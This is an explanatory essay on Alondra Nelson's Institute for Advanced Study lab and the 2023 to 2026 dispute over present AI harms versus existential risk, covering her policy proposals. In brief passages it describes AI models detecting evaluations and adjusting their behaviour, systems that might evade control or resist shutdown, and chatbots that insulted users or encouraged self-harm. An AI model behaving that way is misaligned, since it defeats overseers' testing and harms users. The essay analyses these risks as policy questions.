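# Alondra Nelson's lab and the dispute over present harms and existential risk in AI safety

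## The lab, its director and the 2023 dispute over AI risk

The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab is a social science research group at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, New Jersey. Its founder and director is Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who helped run science policy in the White House from 2021 to 2023. Nelson argues that AI safety has become too narrow, limited to technical problems and talk of human extinction. She wants it to rest on civil rights, public participation and accountability. When she wrote about AI safety in the journal *Science* in July 2023, researchers had already been arguing about extinction talk for months in open letters and the press.

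A few terms are central to the dispute. AI safety is the research field, and the policy label, for preventing harm from AI, and people disagree about how much it should cover. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes very large-scale harm short of extinction. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use cause people, such as discrimination, surveillance, false information and harm from chatbots. Usage varies, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers who study bias sometimes call a risk "existential" when it threatens a particular person or community.

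### What the lab studies

The lab's remit is broader than AI. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's profile page, *Alondra Nelson*, its members examine how new science and technology help or hinder people's civil, political and social rights. Current projects cover the political economy of AI (roughly, who owns it, who pays for it and who profits), the democratic governance of science, and the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems. An earlier group, which met in 2023 and 2024, studied digital platforms as a kind of infrastructure. One question it asked, according to the institute's *PLATFORM* page, was whose history survives when platforms become the default archive.

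*The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026) is a transcript of an October 2026 talk in which Nelson described another project, Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Narratives of AI (SINAI). Her collaborators are Moira Weigel, Carina Albrecht and Yolanda Yujin Zhang. For her part of the project, Nelson has spent 18 months reading technology manifestos. In one, from the venture capital firm Founders Fund, the writers mourn futures that never arrived, such as a 1958 concept car meant to run on a small nuclear reactor. Nelson is interested in who gets to build the future that such writers promise.

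Nelson is open about the values behind the lab. In a podcast interview, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she said the lab's subject is what people should want from innovation. Her own answer was more justice, inclusion and equality for more people. So the lab's members are parties to the dispute over AI risk.

### From genetics to the White House

Nelson told Green that her research on human genetics, which included work on sickle cell anemia, led her to big data and then to AI. Two of her books are about people who took up the tools of medicine even though it had served them badly. *Body and Soul* (2011) is about the Black Panther Party's fight against medical discrimination. *The Social Life of DNA* (2016) is about genetic testing services. According to The Believer, Nelson found that African Americans were early adopters of these services and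 helped drive the business.

Nelson drew a rough rule of method from this history. In a remark reproduced in the Institute for Advanced Study's *An Interview with Alondra Nelson in the Believer*, she said that anyone who wants to understand a technology should begin with the people it has harmed most, who are often also among its first adopters and innovators. A scholar who starts there will probably find it strange to begin an account of AI risk with humanity as a whole.

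Her move into government was also a by-product of her research. In 2016 she began a book on President Obama's science policy. Officials were then planning a database of a million Americans' DNA, and their emphasis on ethics made her suspect that they had been reading social scientists. She interviewed people from the administration for three years. By 2020, she told Ghaziani (2024) in *Lead with Your Heart*, some of them were working on the presidential campaign.

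Under President Biden, Nelson was the first principal deputy director for science and society at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and also served as the office's acting director. The administration took office in the middle of the pandemic, when many Americans distrusted expert advice. In *Alondra Nelson*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she recalled telling people to accept low trust as the condition they had to work in, while others kept asking how to win trust back. Her team consulted the public for about a year to produce the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from October 2022 that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems. She left the White House in February 2023 and rejoined the Institute, according to the University of Virginia's *Former Top White House Technology Official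 Talks AI at UVA*.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The dispute became public a month later, on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs did not pause quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

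The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. The policies they proposed included watermarks for synthetic media, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. They did not mention discrimination, surveillance of the public or the treatment of workers.

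The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, and the paper's authors objected at once. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, calls the harms of AI "real and present" and traces them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The authors agreed with parts of the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they endorsed its watermarking proposal, which they had made themselves in 2021, but complained that hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, their co-author Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

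The letter mentions both propaganda and liability, so it would be unfair to say its signatories ignored the present altogether. The complaint about responsibility seems stronger. Not building bigger systems is the natural remedy if the danger lies in uncontrollable digital minds, but a six-month pause in training would not stop anything companies do with the systems they already have.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the complaint about neglect in mid-May, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn publicly about advanced AI. They wrote that experts had been describing AI's present risks for many years and that those risks did not belong to a science fiction future.

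Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence, which newspapers printed, mentioned no other AI risk, but the organizers acknowledged others in the accompanying text. They wrote in the press release that the world must also address the harms people already feel. In a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reprinted in part, they referred to a broad spectrum of urgent risks and explained that the most severe were hard to raise in public.

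*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published on the website fast.ai the next day, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. Otherwise, the comparison with a pandemic then under way and a nuclear threat made imminent by the war in Ukraine looked weak.

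That argument is strongest against the executives. It is weaker against a signatory who thinks the danger is some years off but will take years to prepare for. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, took roughly this position in the press release, where he said that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19 either.

Over the summer, the argument shifted from what the signatories believed to the effects of what they had said. In June, *Nature*'s editors raised two objections in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Neither objection shows that the risk isn't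 real, because a true warning could have the same effects. The editors went further in their conclusion, contrasting "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "actual risks", which assumes that existential risk isn't real. Price and Connelly quoted those lines in a July reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and counted the journal among critics who wanted to push the question aside.

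In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing both kinds of danger. Two days later the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023).

### Two camps, and the trouble with counting two

By the end of 2023, people commonly described the dispute as a war between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues wrote a paper to challenge that description, first posted in December 2023 and revised in September 2024. They use the capitalized terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" for two stereotypes that they do not endorse. The stereotypical Ethics person cares about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, sees the causes as social, and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified. The stereotypical Alignment person cares mainly about a powerful AI whose goals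 conflict with human interests, sees the problem as technical, and thinks the excitement is justified.

Ethics, in their account, has these complaints about Alignment:

- Its members put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence and never explain how AI would bring one about.
- They come from a narrow set of elite, mostly white and male backgrounds, and so overlook harms that fall on minorities.
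- They draw money, students and officials' attention away from damage that is already happening. This is the distraction claim, and Bristow and colleagues note that some in the Alignment camp dispute it.
- They have brushed aside the expertise of people who had studied algorithmic harm for years, some of whom suffered professionally for speaking up.

Alignment researchers answer that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and often with insults. They argue that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody has a method for ensuring that an AI's goals fit with human ones. Working only on algorithmic harms might therefore be futile in the face of a larger disaster. They also resent the charge that their concerns come from a corrupt ideology, since the case for preventing a catastrophe does not depend on who else believes in it.

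Bristow and colleagues call the binary false. Both groups doubt that technology companies will take responsibility seriously, want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later. There are also far more than two positions. Accelerationists, open-source developers, security professionals and people in poorer countries fit neither stereotype, and someone can believe both that AI will soon do most economically useful work and that corporate power is the main danger. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction is also misleading, since it implies that a person whom the police wrongly single out because of a biased system has no safety problem.

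They support this with examples and citations rather than a survey, so it is unclear how many researchers hold mixed views. They also concede that there is a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that it drives many of the other disagreements. Alignment researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if not zero. People who differ that much will divide a budget differently, even if they discuss it politely. Bristow and colleagues' better suggestion may be to test the claims that can be tested, including whether the two causes really compete for attention and resources.

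The account above describes 2023 and its aftermath. By August 2025, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) was comparing three narratives in its study of how competing visions of AI risk shape government decisions.

### Nelson, the lab and the Working Group

Nelson's name is attached to several kinds of work that are easy to confuse. She wrote some of it alone, such as Nelson (2026), *Field Theory*, an essay on AI as a subject and a tool of social science. She wrote other pieces with collaborators, including the 2023 *Science* editorial with the philosopher Seth Lazar. The lab's own projects are collective research. In the AI Democracy Projects, for instance, she worked with the journalist Julia Angwin and others to test how AI models answer questions about elections. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page lists all of these together with papers by the AI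 Policy and Governance Working Group, which has its own members and positions.

The Working Group bears most directly on the 2023 dispute. Civic Science Fellows' *Centering the Humanity in Technology* (2025) describes it as one of the lab's flagship projects, with meetings that combine private sessions and public workshops. At one in Hawaii, teachers and artists discussed how generative AI was affecting their work. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* page lists 37 members, including Hendrycks, whose organization ran the extinction statement. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, both known for auditing AI systems for harms to the people who encounter them, are also members. Bristow and colleagues cite the group's policy recommendations as an example of collaboration between the two sides.

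Its members agree that present-day harms and "neglected risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention. On that basis, they sent the US Commerce Department recommendations in June 2023 on evaluating AI systems and on access to them, and advised the United Nations on global governance that September. Members take part in a personal capacity, so none of this binds their employers. Their agreement also doesn't settle which of the two problems should get additional funding.

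In 2023, Nelson and Gebru both signed a statement against AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that when Nelson shared it on Twitter, she cited the Working Group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. She has also kept working with people from the other side of the argument. In September 2024 she co-wrote a declaration on the scientific understanding of AI with Bengio and Hendrycks, and since that year she has been Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

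## What Nelson argues about existential risk, and the replies

Nelson says little about extinction itself. Between 2023 and 2026 she made several narrower claims about how researchers study AI risk, how companies talk about it and whom they consult. A reader could accept some and reject others, and most are compatible with taking the risk of extinction seriously.

### The *Science* editorial

In July 2023 Lazar and Nelson (2023) complained in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were reportedly putting money into AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had also just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit, which it held at Bletchley Park that November. Companies and governments were therefore setting research priorities while, in Lazar and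 Nelson's view, the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers of advanced AI."

A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a short notice about the editorial, Lazar explained that the aim was to look at AI's risks in the context of the larger systems the technology belongs to.

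The editorial covers "potential" dangers, so its approach is meant for future risks as well as present ones. The word "only" is harder to defend. If a sociotechnical approach includes the technical work, few people would object, since even a perfect method of controlling AI would need some institution to insist on its use. But if the authors wanted to move money from technical work to social research, they would have to show that social research does more to reduce a given danger. A study of incentives might explain why a company released a model too early, but it would not show whether the model would resist being shut down.

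Lazar had already gone further that May, when he and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan wrote the fast.ai essay questioning the urgency of the extinction statement. According to *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a summary by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, the three argued that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI rather than directly from AI. They thought the best protection was to build research communities that work on better-understood risks from actual systems. Nelson did not co-write the essay, and it would be a mistake to attribute its theory of existential risk to her.

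A month after the editorial, Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, also argued that work on present problems could reduce existential risk. They did not mention Nelson, but were answering the general complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They argued that the two problems share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Another is competition combined with weak accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users.

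They proposed four remedies:

- stronger democratic oversight of the computing power and data that AI developers use
- independent audits of AI labs
- human oversight of critical decisions, with a ban on some very risky uses
- more spending on safety, transparency and research into social effects, and less on making systems smarter

Brauner and Chan concede a good deal to Nelson here. Much of their diagnosis is about institutions, and they complain, as she does, that the public has almost no say over which models companies build. Chan's biographical note describes his research as covering "technical and socio-technical problems in AI safety."

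But the argument from shared causes has a gap, because audits would reduce both kinds of harm only if auditors had tests for both. An auditor checks a hiring tool for racial bias by comparing its results across groups, which would not expose a system that was evading human control. Brauner and Chan say that audits could catch such behavior in future, and admit that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

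Part of the dispute is over the word "safety." *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety to include any work to prevent harm from AI. By that definition, the trust and safety teams were already doing AI safety, and the companies that cut them were cutting safety work. This would settle Nelson's complaint about the field's boundaries, but funders with limited money would still have to choose between projects.

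### Thin and thick alignment

In a lecture at Oxford in October 2023, Nelson described the usual approach to alignment as thin and called it "much too narrow". Kyle Van Oosterum, a doctoral student in philosophy, summarized the lecture in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*. Thin alignment is the technical task of getting a model to do what its developers intend, while thick alignment also examines context, power and meaning, and involves the people affected.

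The terms "thin" and "thick" description come from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who borrowed them from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, one boy's eyelid twitches and another boy winks at a friend. A thin description would be the same for both, while a thick description would include that the second boy is sending a signal to someone who can understand it. Geertz thought that anthropologists needed thick descriptions to understand a culture, and that they could only get them by working inside a village. He was also the founding faculty member of the school where Nelson now works.

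For an AI system, the equivalent of the wink is everything a log of inputs and outputs leaves out. Nelson's definition covers work that describes how people use a system, what incentives shaped it and who holds power through it. She added that such work would "both reflect and constitute human values." Nelson thinks society is still negotiating what it wants from AI, so the values partly come out of that negotiation, and the people a system affects have to take part in it. An engineer might instead treat values as a list to collect and then encode.

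Her main example, from the February 2026 podcast with Nelson and Green, is young people who become besotted with chatbots, in some cases leading to suicide or self-harm. Developers had aligned those chatbots to some degree, she said, since a given range of inputs produced fairly reliable outputs. But people also went to them for therapy and companionship. With a thick approach, she argued, developers would have anticipated this as a very human thing to do and discussed it before release instead of after a death. She did not claim that this would prevent every harm.

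A technical researcher could object that a chatbot that encourages self-harm isn't aligned even in the thin sense, because no developer intended it to do that. It is hard to say where the thin sense ends. Brauner and Chan describe a health system that wanted an algorithm to allocate care by need and used past spending to measure need. Because less money had historically gone to Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan treat this as a system failing to behave as its designers intended. The example would support Nelson's argument just as well, because a designer had to know something about race and American medicine to see what was wrong with the measure.

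Thick alignment therefore looks most useful for deciding what developers should intend and for noticing where a convenient measurement will mislead them. It is less useful against the failure that existential-risk researchers fear most, in which a capable system pursues a goal that nobody chose. Even if a community worked out its values carefully, someone would still need a technical method for making the system follow them. Van Oosterum's summary is consistent with this, since it describes the technical encoding of values as challenging and important.

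A deeper disagreement concerns why AI systems are so hard to understand. In the University of Virginia's *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, in autumn 2024, Nelson criticized developers who say they built their systems but have no idea how they work. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology," meaning learned ignorance. As she sees it, companies stop investigating once a product works well enough to sell. In her 2026 essay on AI and social science, Nelson wrote that opacity is a political and economic strategy as well as a technical condition, because commercial incentives make it profitable.

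Brauner and Chan would probably put more of the blame on the science, since the first root cause they name is an unsolved problem. Both explanations could be right, because a company could spend far more on understanding its models and still fail. Nelson partly conceded this at Virginia, where she welcomed research into the basic mathematics of these systems by DARPA and ARIA, American and British government research agencies. But she argued that companies should do more of this work themselves, so that public money could go elsewhere.

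### Extinction warnings and public distrust

Nelson's most direct criticism of extinction talk is about its effect on the public. She told Green that mistrust of AI was high and growing in countries such as the United States and Britain partly because people had released a product and then announced that it was so powerful that everyone might die, adding, in her paraphrase, "We can't stop ourselves. We won't pause." She blamed a lack of self-awareness among "well-meaning" computer scientists, who had not considered that the story would make people afraid for their jobs, their healthcare and their children's mental health.

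Nelson cited surveys by the Pew Research Center and the Edelman Trust Barometer. As she used them, they support the claim that mistrust is high, but not her explanation for it. She also offers another cause. At Virginia, she recalled telling Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that she wished the company had taken another day, week or month to talk to teachers before releasing ChatGPT. Schools responded to the sudden release by banning the tool and running students' essays through detection software that did not work, which alone could have damaged trust. Warnings of extinction also made news around the world, so they cannot fully explain why mistrust is especially high in the West.

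Even if the warnings did cause distrust, the scientists may have been right to give them, because someone who believes a technology could kill people has good reason to say so. Nelson's criticism is stronger against a company that gives the warning and sells the product anyway.

She doesn't always treat distrust as damage, either. In a March 2025 interview, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), she said that many AI products had not earned the public's trust, and that people had a say because companies need them to adopt the technology. Presumably she wants companies to earn that trust. In that case, some of the distrust she regrets in the podcast also gives the public its leverage.

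Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a harsher version of her complaint in 2026, after an attack that it links to "doomer" ideas about AI. It suggests that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of how a technical community focused on existential risk had raised the alarm. Nelson spoke of fear and mistrust and did not mention violence. The activist group PauseAI condemned the attack. The suspect had reportedly posted on its public Discord server.

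### The Paris speech and the "hard safety frame"

On February 10, 2025, Nelson spoke at the Élysée Palace during the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. In *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), she told the leaders there that AI's purpose is to serve people, and that efficiency and scale are only functions. She rejected the idea that countries must trade safety for progress, or rights for innovation, citing as historical evidence that environmental standards drove the development of catalytic converters and aviation rules produced safer aircraft. She also said that research on aligning AI with human values had yielded "sharper methods and better models," which is more favorable than anything in her remarks on thin alignment.

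Two successful regulations show that safety and progress can go together, but not that they always do. The delay she wanted before ChatGPT's release would have had some downside for OpenAI, even if it was worth it. Her claim is more convincing as a warning against assuming that safety and progress conflict before checking. In the podcast, she illustrated her claim with basketball, saying that without the constraint of the three-point line, nobody would have seen Stephen Curry's artistry as a shooter.

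The last fallacy was that AI will inevitably bring great public benefits. Nelson argued that neither algorithms nor markets guarantee them, and that people have to cultivate them through democratic institutions. This isn't an objection to existential risk, because people who fear extinction also think a good outcome isn't guaranteed. They would only add that a bad one might be permanent. Nelson said she was "sober about the threats" of AI and named discrimination, dangers to security and damage to social cohesion, but did not mention extinction.

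Some of Nelson's colleagues in AI safety were dismayed by the summit. She told Hendrix a month later that they had complained about the organizers suddenly replacing "safety" with "action" in its name. Nelson replied that it had been the Action Summit from the first announcement, and that the plan was to broaden the international discussion and pivot "slightly away" from what she called a hard safety frame. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* similarly describes policymakers turning away from the 2023 and 2024 meetings' focus on existential risk.

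If talk of extinction had been crowding out civil rights, the Paris summit was a chance for civil rights to get more attention. Afterwards, Nelson mostly described competition between states. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to promote American dominance in AI and to warn other governments against regulating American firms. Nelson summed up his message as a choice between "us or them." One summit, held weeks after a change of government in Washington, can't settle whether attention taken from existential risk will go to the harms Nelson cares about, but this one is a reason to doubt that it will.

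### How far she rejects existential risk

In the podcast, the Virginia talk and the Paris speech, Nelson neither puts a probability on extinction nor calls it impossible. At Virginia she spoke of both near-term and "farther term" risks. She raised catastrophic risk to argue that, even as people discussed it, companies were releasing new models at regular intervals and nobody was testing whether they were safe. That was an exaggeration, and in the podcast she acknowledged that chatbots had probably gone through some bare minimum of safety testing. She wanted verified testing before release, which would also suit someone whose main worry is catastrophe. According to Foreign Policy, she has also argued that the United States must find ways to work with China on the significant risk that AI poses.

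Nelson has also chosen to work with people who are very concerned about existential risk. She told Green that she started the AI Policy and Governance Working Group in 2023, in collaboration with people from Google DeepMind, because policymakers kept hearing that AI researchers were "warring tribes" who agreed on nothing. She deliberately included people with that concern in the group. The same willingness to cooperate led to the 2024 Manhattan Declaration, which she drafted with Bengio, and to her work as a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which first appeared in an interim edition that year. An adviser need not endorse every finding, so the role is better evidence that she thinks the subject deserves study than that she expects a disaster.

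Still, her examples are nearly always about the present. In 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9* (2026), the host asked her for transformative or concerning uses of AI in American society. Her worrying examples were software that rejects job applicants before anyone reads their résumés, predictive policing, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses on how to skim workers' tips. The question was about current uses, so her answer doesn't prove much, but her examples elsewhere are similar. This focus on the present leaves her open to an objection about scale.

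Price and Connelly made that objection in July 2023, when they argued that very large harms deserve attention even if they are unlikely. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, for example, the expected loss would be eight million lives, more than almost any present harm could cause. Critics reply that nobody knows the right probability. At one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives, and the argument would be much weaker unless one also counted future generations.

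Price and Connelly were answering *Nature*'s editors. Their argument is weaker against Nelson, who has not told anyone to stop talking about doomsday. It gives a reason to work on extreme risks, but it doesn't show that the current technical agenda is the right way to do so, which is what she and Lazar disputed. Still, if Nelson accepts that an extreme risk is possible, she needs to explain how thick alignment would reduce it, and the chatbot example doesn't do that.

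Timnit Gebru takes a much harder line. In an interview on October 1, 2026, shortly after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she said that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture," meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they could escape liability under existing laws. The timing helped her case, because two days earlier President Trump and leading AI executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

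Nelson agrees with Gebru that companies should not regulate themselves, but they differ over motives. Gebru sees marketing, while Nelson sees well-meaning scientists who communicate badly. At Virginia she called executives' pleas for regulation "political theater," but added that "they do kind of mean it," because companies find it risky to operate without clear rules. Brauner and Chan had already answered the charge of industry hype in 2023 by pointing out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry. Gebru's criticism could be right about the executives without refuting the academics' reasons. A system's faults are also not evidence that it is harmless, since an unreliable system can still be dangerous.

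Three weeks after Gebru's interview, Nelson gave her talk about technology manifestos, hosted by Hendrix and Tucker, and asked who gets to build the future. Besides the nuclear car, the Founders Fund manifesto mentions Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 expectation of commercial flights into space. It also jokes that people got a cheap flight to Cabo instead of the starship *Enterprise*, which Nelson said still makes her laugh. Nelson reads the manifesto as blaming a loss of nerve. Her question applies as much to people who predict extinction as to the investors behind the manifesto, though in her opening remarks she put it only to the investors.

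## Nelson's policy proposals for civil rights and accountability

Nelson helped write the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) before the argument about extinction began. It was published a month before ChatGPT was released. Her team was thinking mostly about software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or medical care, and many of her later proposals build on the Blueprint.

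### A year of asking the public

The consultation began with an article in *Wired*. Nelson and a colleague asked what Americans hoped for and feared from AI, and gave a White House email address for replies. Nelson told Green that fewer replies arrived than the team expected, though a spam filter had probably stopped some. Civil society groups led online workshops on topics such as privacy. Each member of the team also kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students.

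In their post announcing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) reported hearing from hundreds of people, nearly all of whom wanted clear federal leadership. People who volunteer for a consultation about AI probably worry about it more than most, so this is weak evidence of what the country as a whole wants. Nelson told Green that people in AI policy had already said everything in the document, and that what mattered was that the White House was saying it, in language that assumed no expertise. She saw the plain language as a lesson from the pandemic, when scientists had explained vaccines to the public in technical terms.

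### Five protections, with safety first

The team settled on five protections:

- **Safe and effective systems:** people should have protection from systems that are dangerous or don't work.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** algorithms should not discriminate, and developers should design them equitably.
- **Data privacy:** systems should have built-in safeguards against abuse of personal data, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
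- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a problem quickly.

Safety is the first item on the list of rights from Nelson's team, though the order alone doesn't prove that the team ranked it above the others. The detailed guidance is demanding. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Safe and Effective Systems*, developers should consult the communities affected, test a system before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. They should reduce unsafe outcomes even from uses they didn't intend, and be prepared not to deploy the system.

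People who worry mainly about catastrophe would want most of that too. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the five protections to existential risk and rates this one by far the best fit. Its author also noticed that the list of example systems left out generative systems like GPT, and suspected the omission was deliberate.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* defines the Blueprint's scope as automated systems that could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. A crude scoring formula can fall within that scope if a hospital uses it to allocate care, but a much more capable model might not if nobody outside the laboratory has encountered it yet.

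The Blueprint is not law. Its disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document*, states that the Blueprint is not government policy and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States. It also acknowledges that police might have reason to withhold notice. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department concentrating on medical AI and the housing department investigating discrimination in housing prices. The protections would therefore depend on other laws and on agencies that wanted to use them.

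### Who would have to do what

The following June, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023) turned some of these principles into duties. Nelson was one of its 21 signatories. They placed the first responsibility on developers. They wanted government to encourage or require both developers and businesses that deploy AI to evaluate their systems before and after release, and they wanted results such as harms and failures to be made public.

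Most of the other recommendations were for government. It should require companies to give qualified researchers and auditors access to systems used in high-stakes areas, scrutinize contract terms that forbid audits, and consider protecting good-faith auditors from retaliation. A board like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies could check AI auditors' qualifications. An agency buying an AI system could hire an independent evaluator at the same time.

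The group's proposals also cover catastrophic risk. The group listed bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and misuse together as things to test for, and accepted that governments might need to restrict access to some open-source systems to prevent "potentially catastrophic harms." It warned that highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what evaluators were testing for and adjust their behavior, so existing evaluations could not give credible assurance in many settings. Better access for auditors would not solve that problem, and the group asked government to fund research on more robust tests. This partly addresses the gap in Brauner and Chan's argument about audits.

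Nelson left this out when she spoke for herself four months later. Nelson (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, listed seven points of "burgeoning consensus", beginning again with safe and effective systems. Five of them match the Blueprint fairly closely. The other two were that AI should work for national security and that the United States should set international standards. She asked Congress to do the following:

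- protect personal data
- authorize or fund risk assessment and auditing
- require basic consumer protections and a duty of care
- prohibit algorithmic discrimination
- stop the same large companies from dominating the market

Nelson did not mention catastrophic or existential risk in the statement. She said that the harms of AI might get worse, but her examples were lost jobs, wrongful imprisonment, denied mortgages and threats to elections. The forum was about innovation, which may partly explain this. When she said that "now is not the time to pause", she was probably warning against delay in passing laws, because she immediately went on to say that Congress should act, though the line sounds like an answer to the open letter from that March.

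In January 2024, Nelson made her case to foreign policy readers in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Nelson, 2024), a *Foreign Affairs* article subtitled *Focus on Its Possibilities, Not Its Perils*. Read literally, the subtitle plays down discrimination as much as extinction, but it is weak evidence of Nelson's views because editors often write subtitles. It probably reflects the idea she expressed in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, where she called governance an essential component of innovation.

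Nelson returned to extreme risks in July 2025, when she and 19 other researchers published an article in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and sorted risks by how strong the evidence was. Scams, nonconsensual intimate images, bias and violations of privacy were already causing harm. The evidence was only partial for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI, and experts' predictions about them varied widely.

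The 20 authors treated that disagreement as a reason to produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, and track harm after deployment. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to study misuse and can lose their accounts for it. They acknowledged that a call for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, citing the tobacco industry's use of inconclusive studies.

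This may be the easiest of Nelson's proposals for both sides of the 2023 dispute to accept. People who think loss of control is very unlikely and people who expect it within a decade can both support measuring it, though they would still disagree about what to do in the meantime. The article sets no threshold at which partial evidence should stop a release, but its authors recommended strengthening defenses that would help regardless of what AI can do, such as more secure software.

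### An ELSI program for AI

Later that year Nelson proposed ELSI as a model for AI. ELSI is research on ethical, legal and social implications that began alongside the Human Genome Project. American funding legislation initially reserved 3 percent of the project's budget for this research, and later 5 percent. Brigitte Nerlich responded to the proposal in *Participation at the core* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public. She summarizes Nelson's four principles for AI as integrated ethical research, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence gathering.

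Nelson gave Green an example of what such a program can achieve. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Nelson admitted that years of ethical discussion had not prevented this, but she said the discussion was why the international community called it wrong almost at once. By contrast, when a young person dies after using a chatbot, people still argue about whether the chatbot or the child was responsible.

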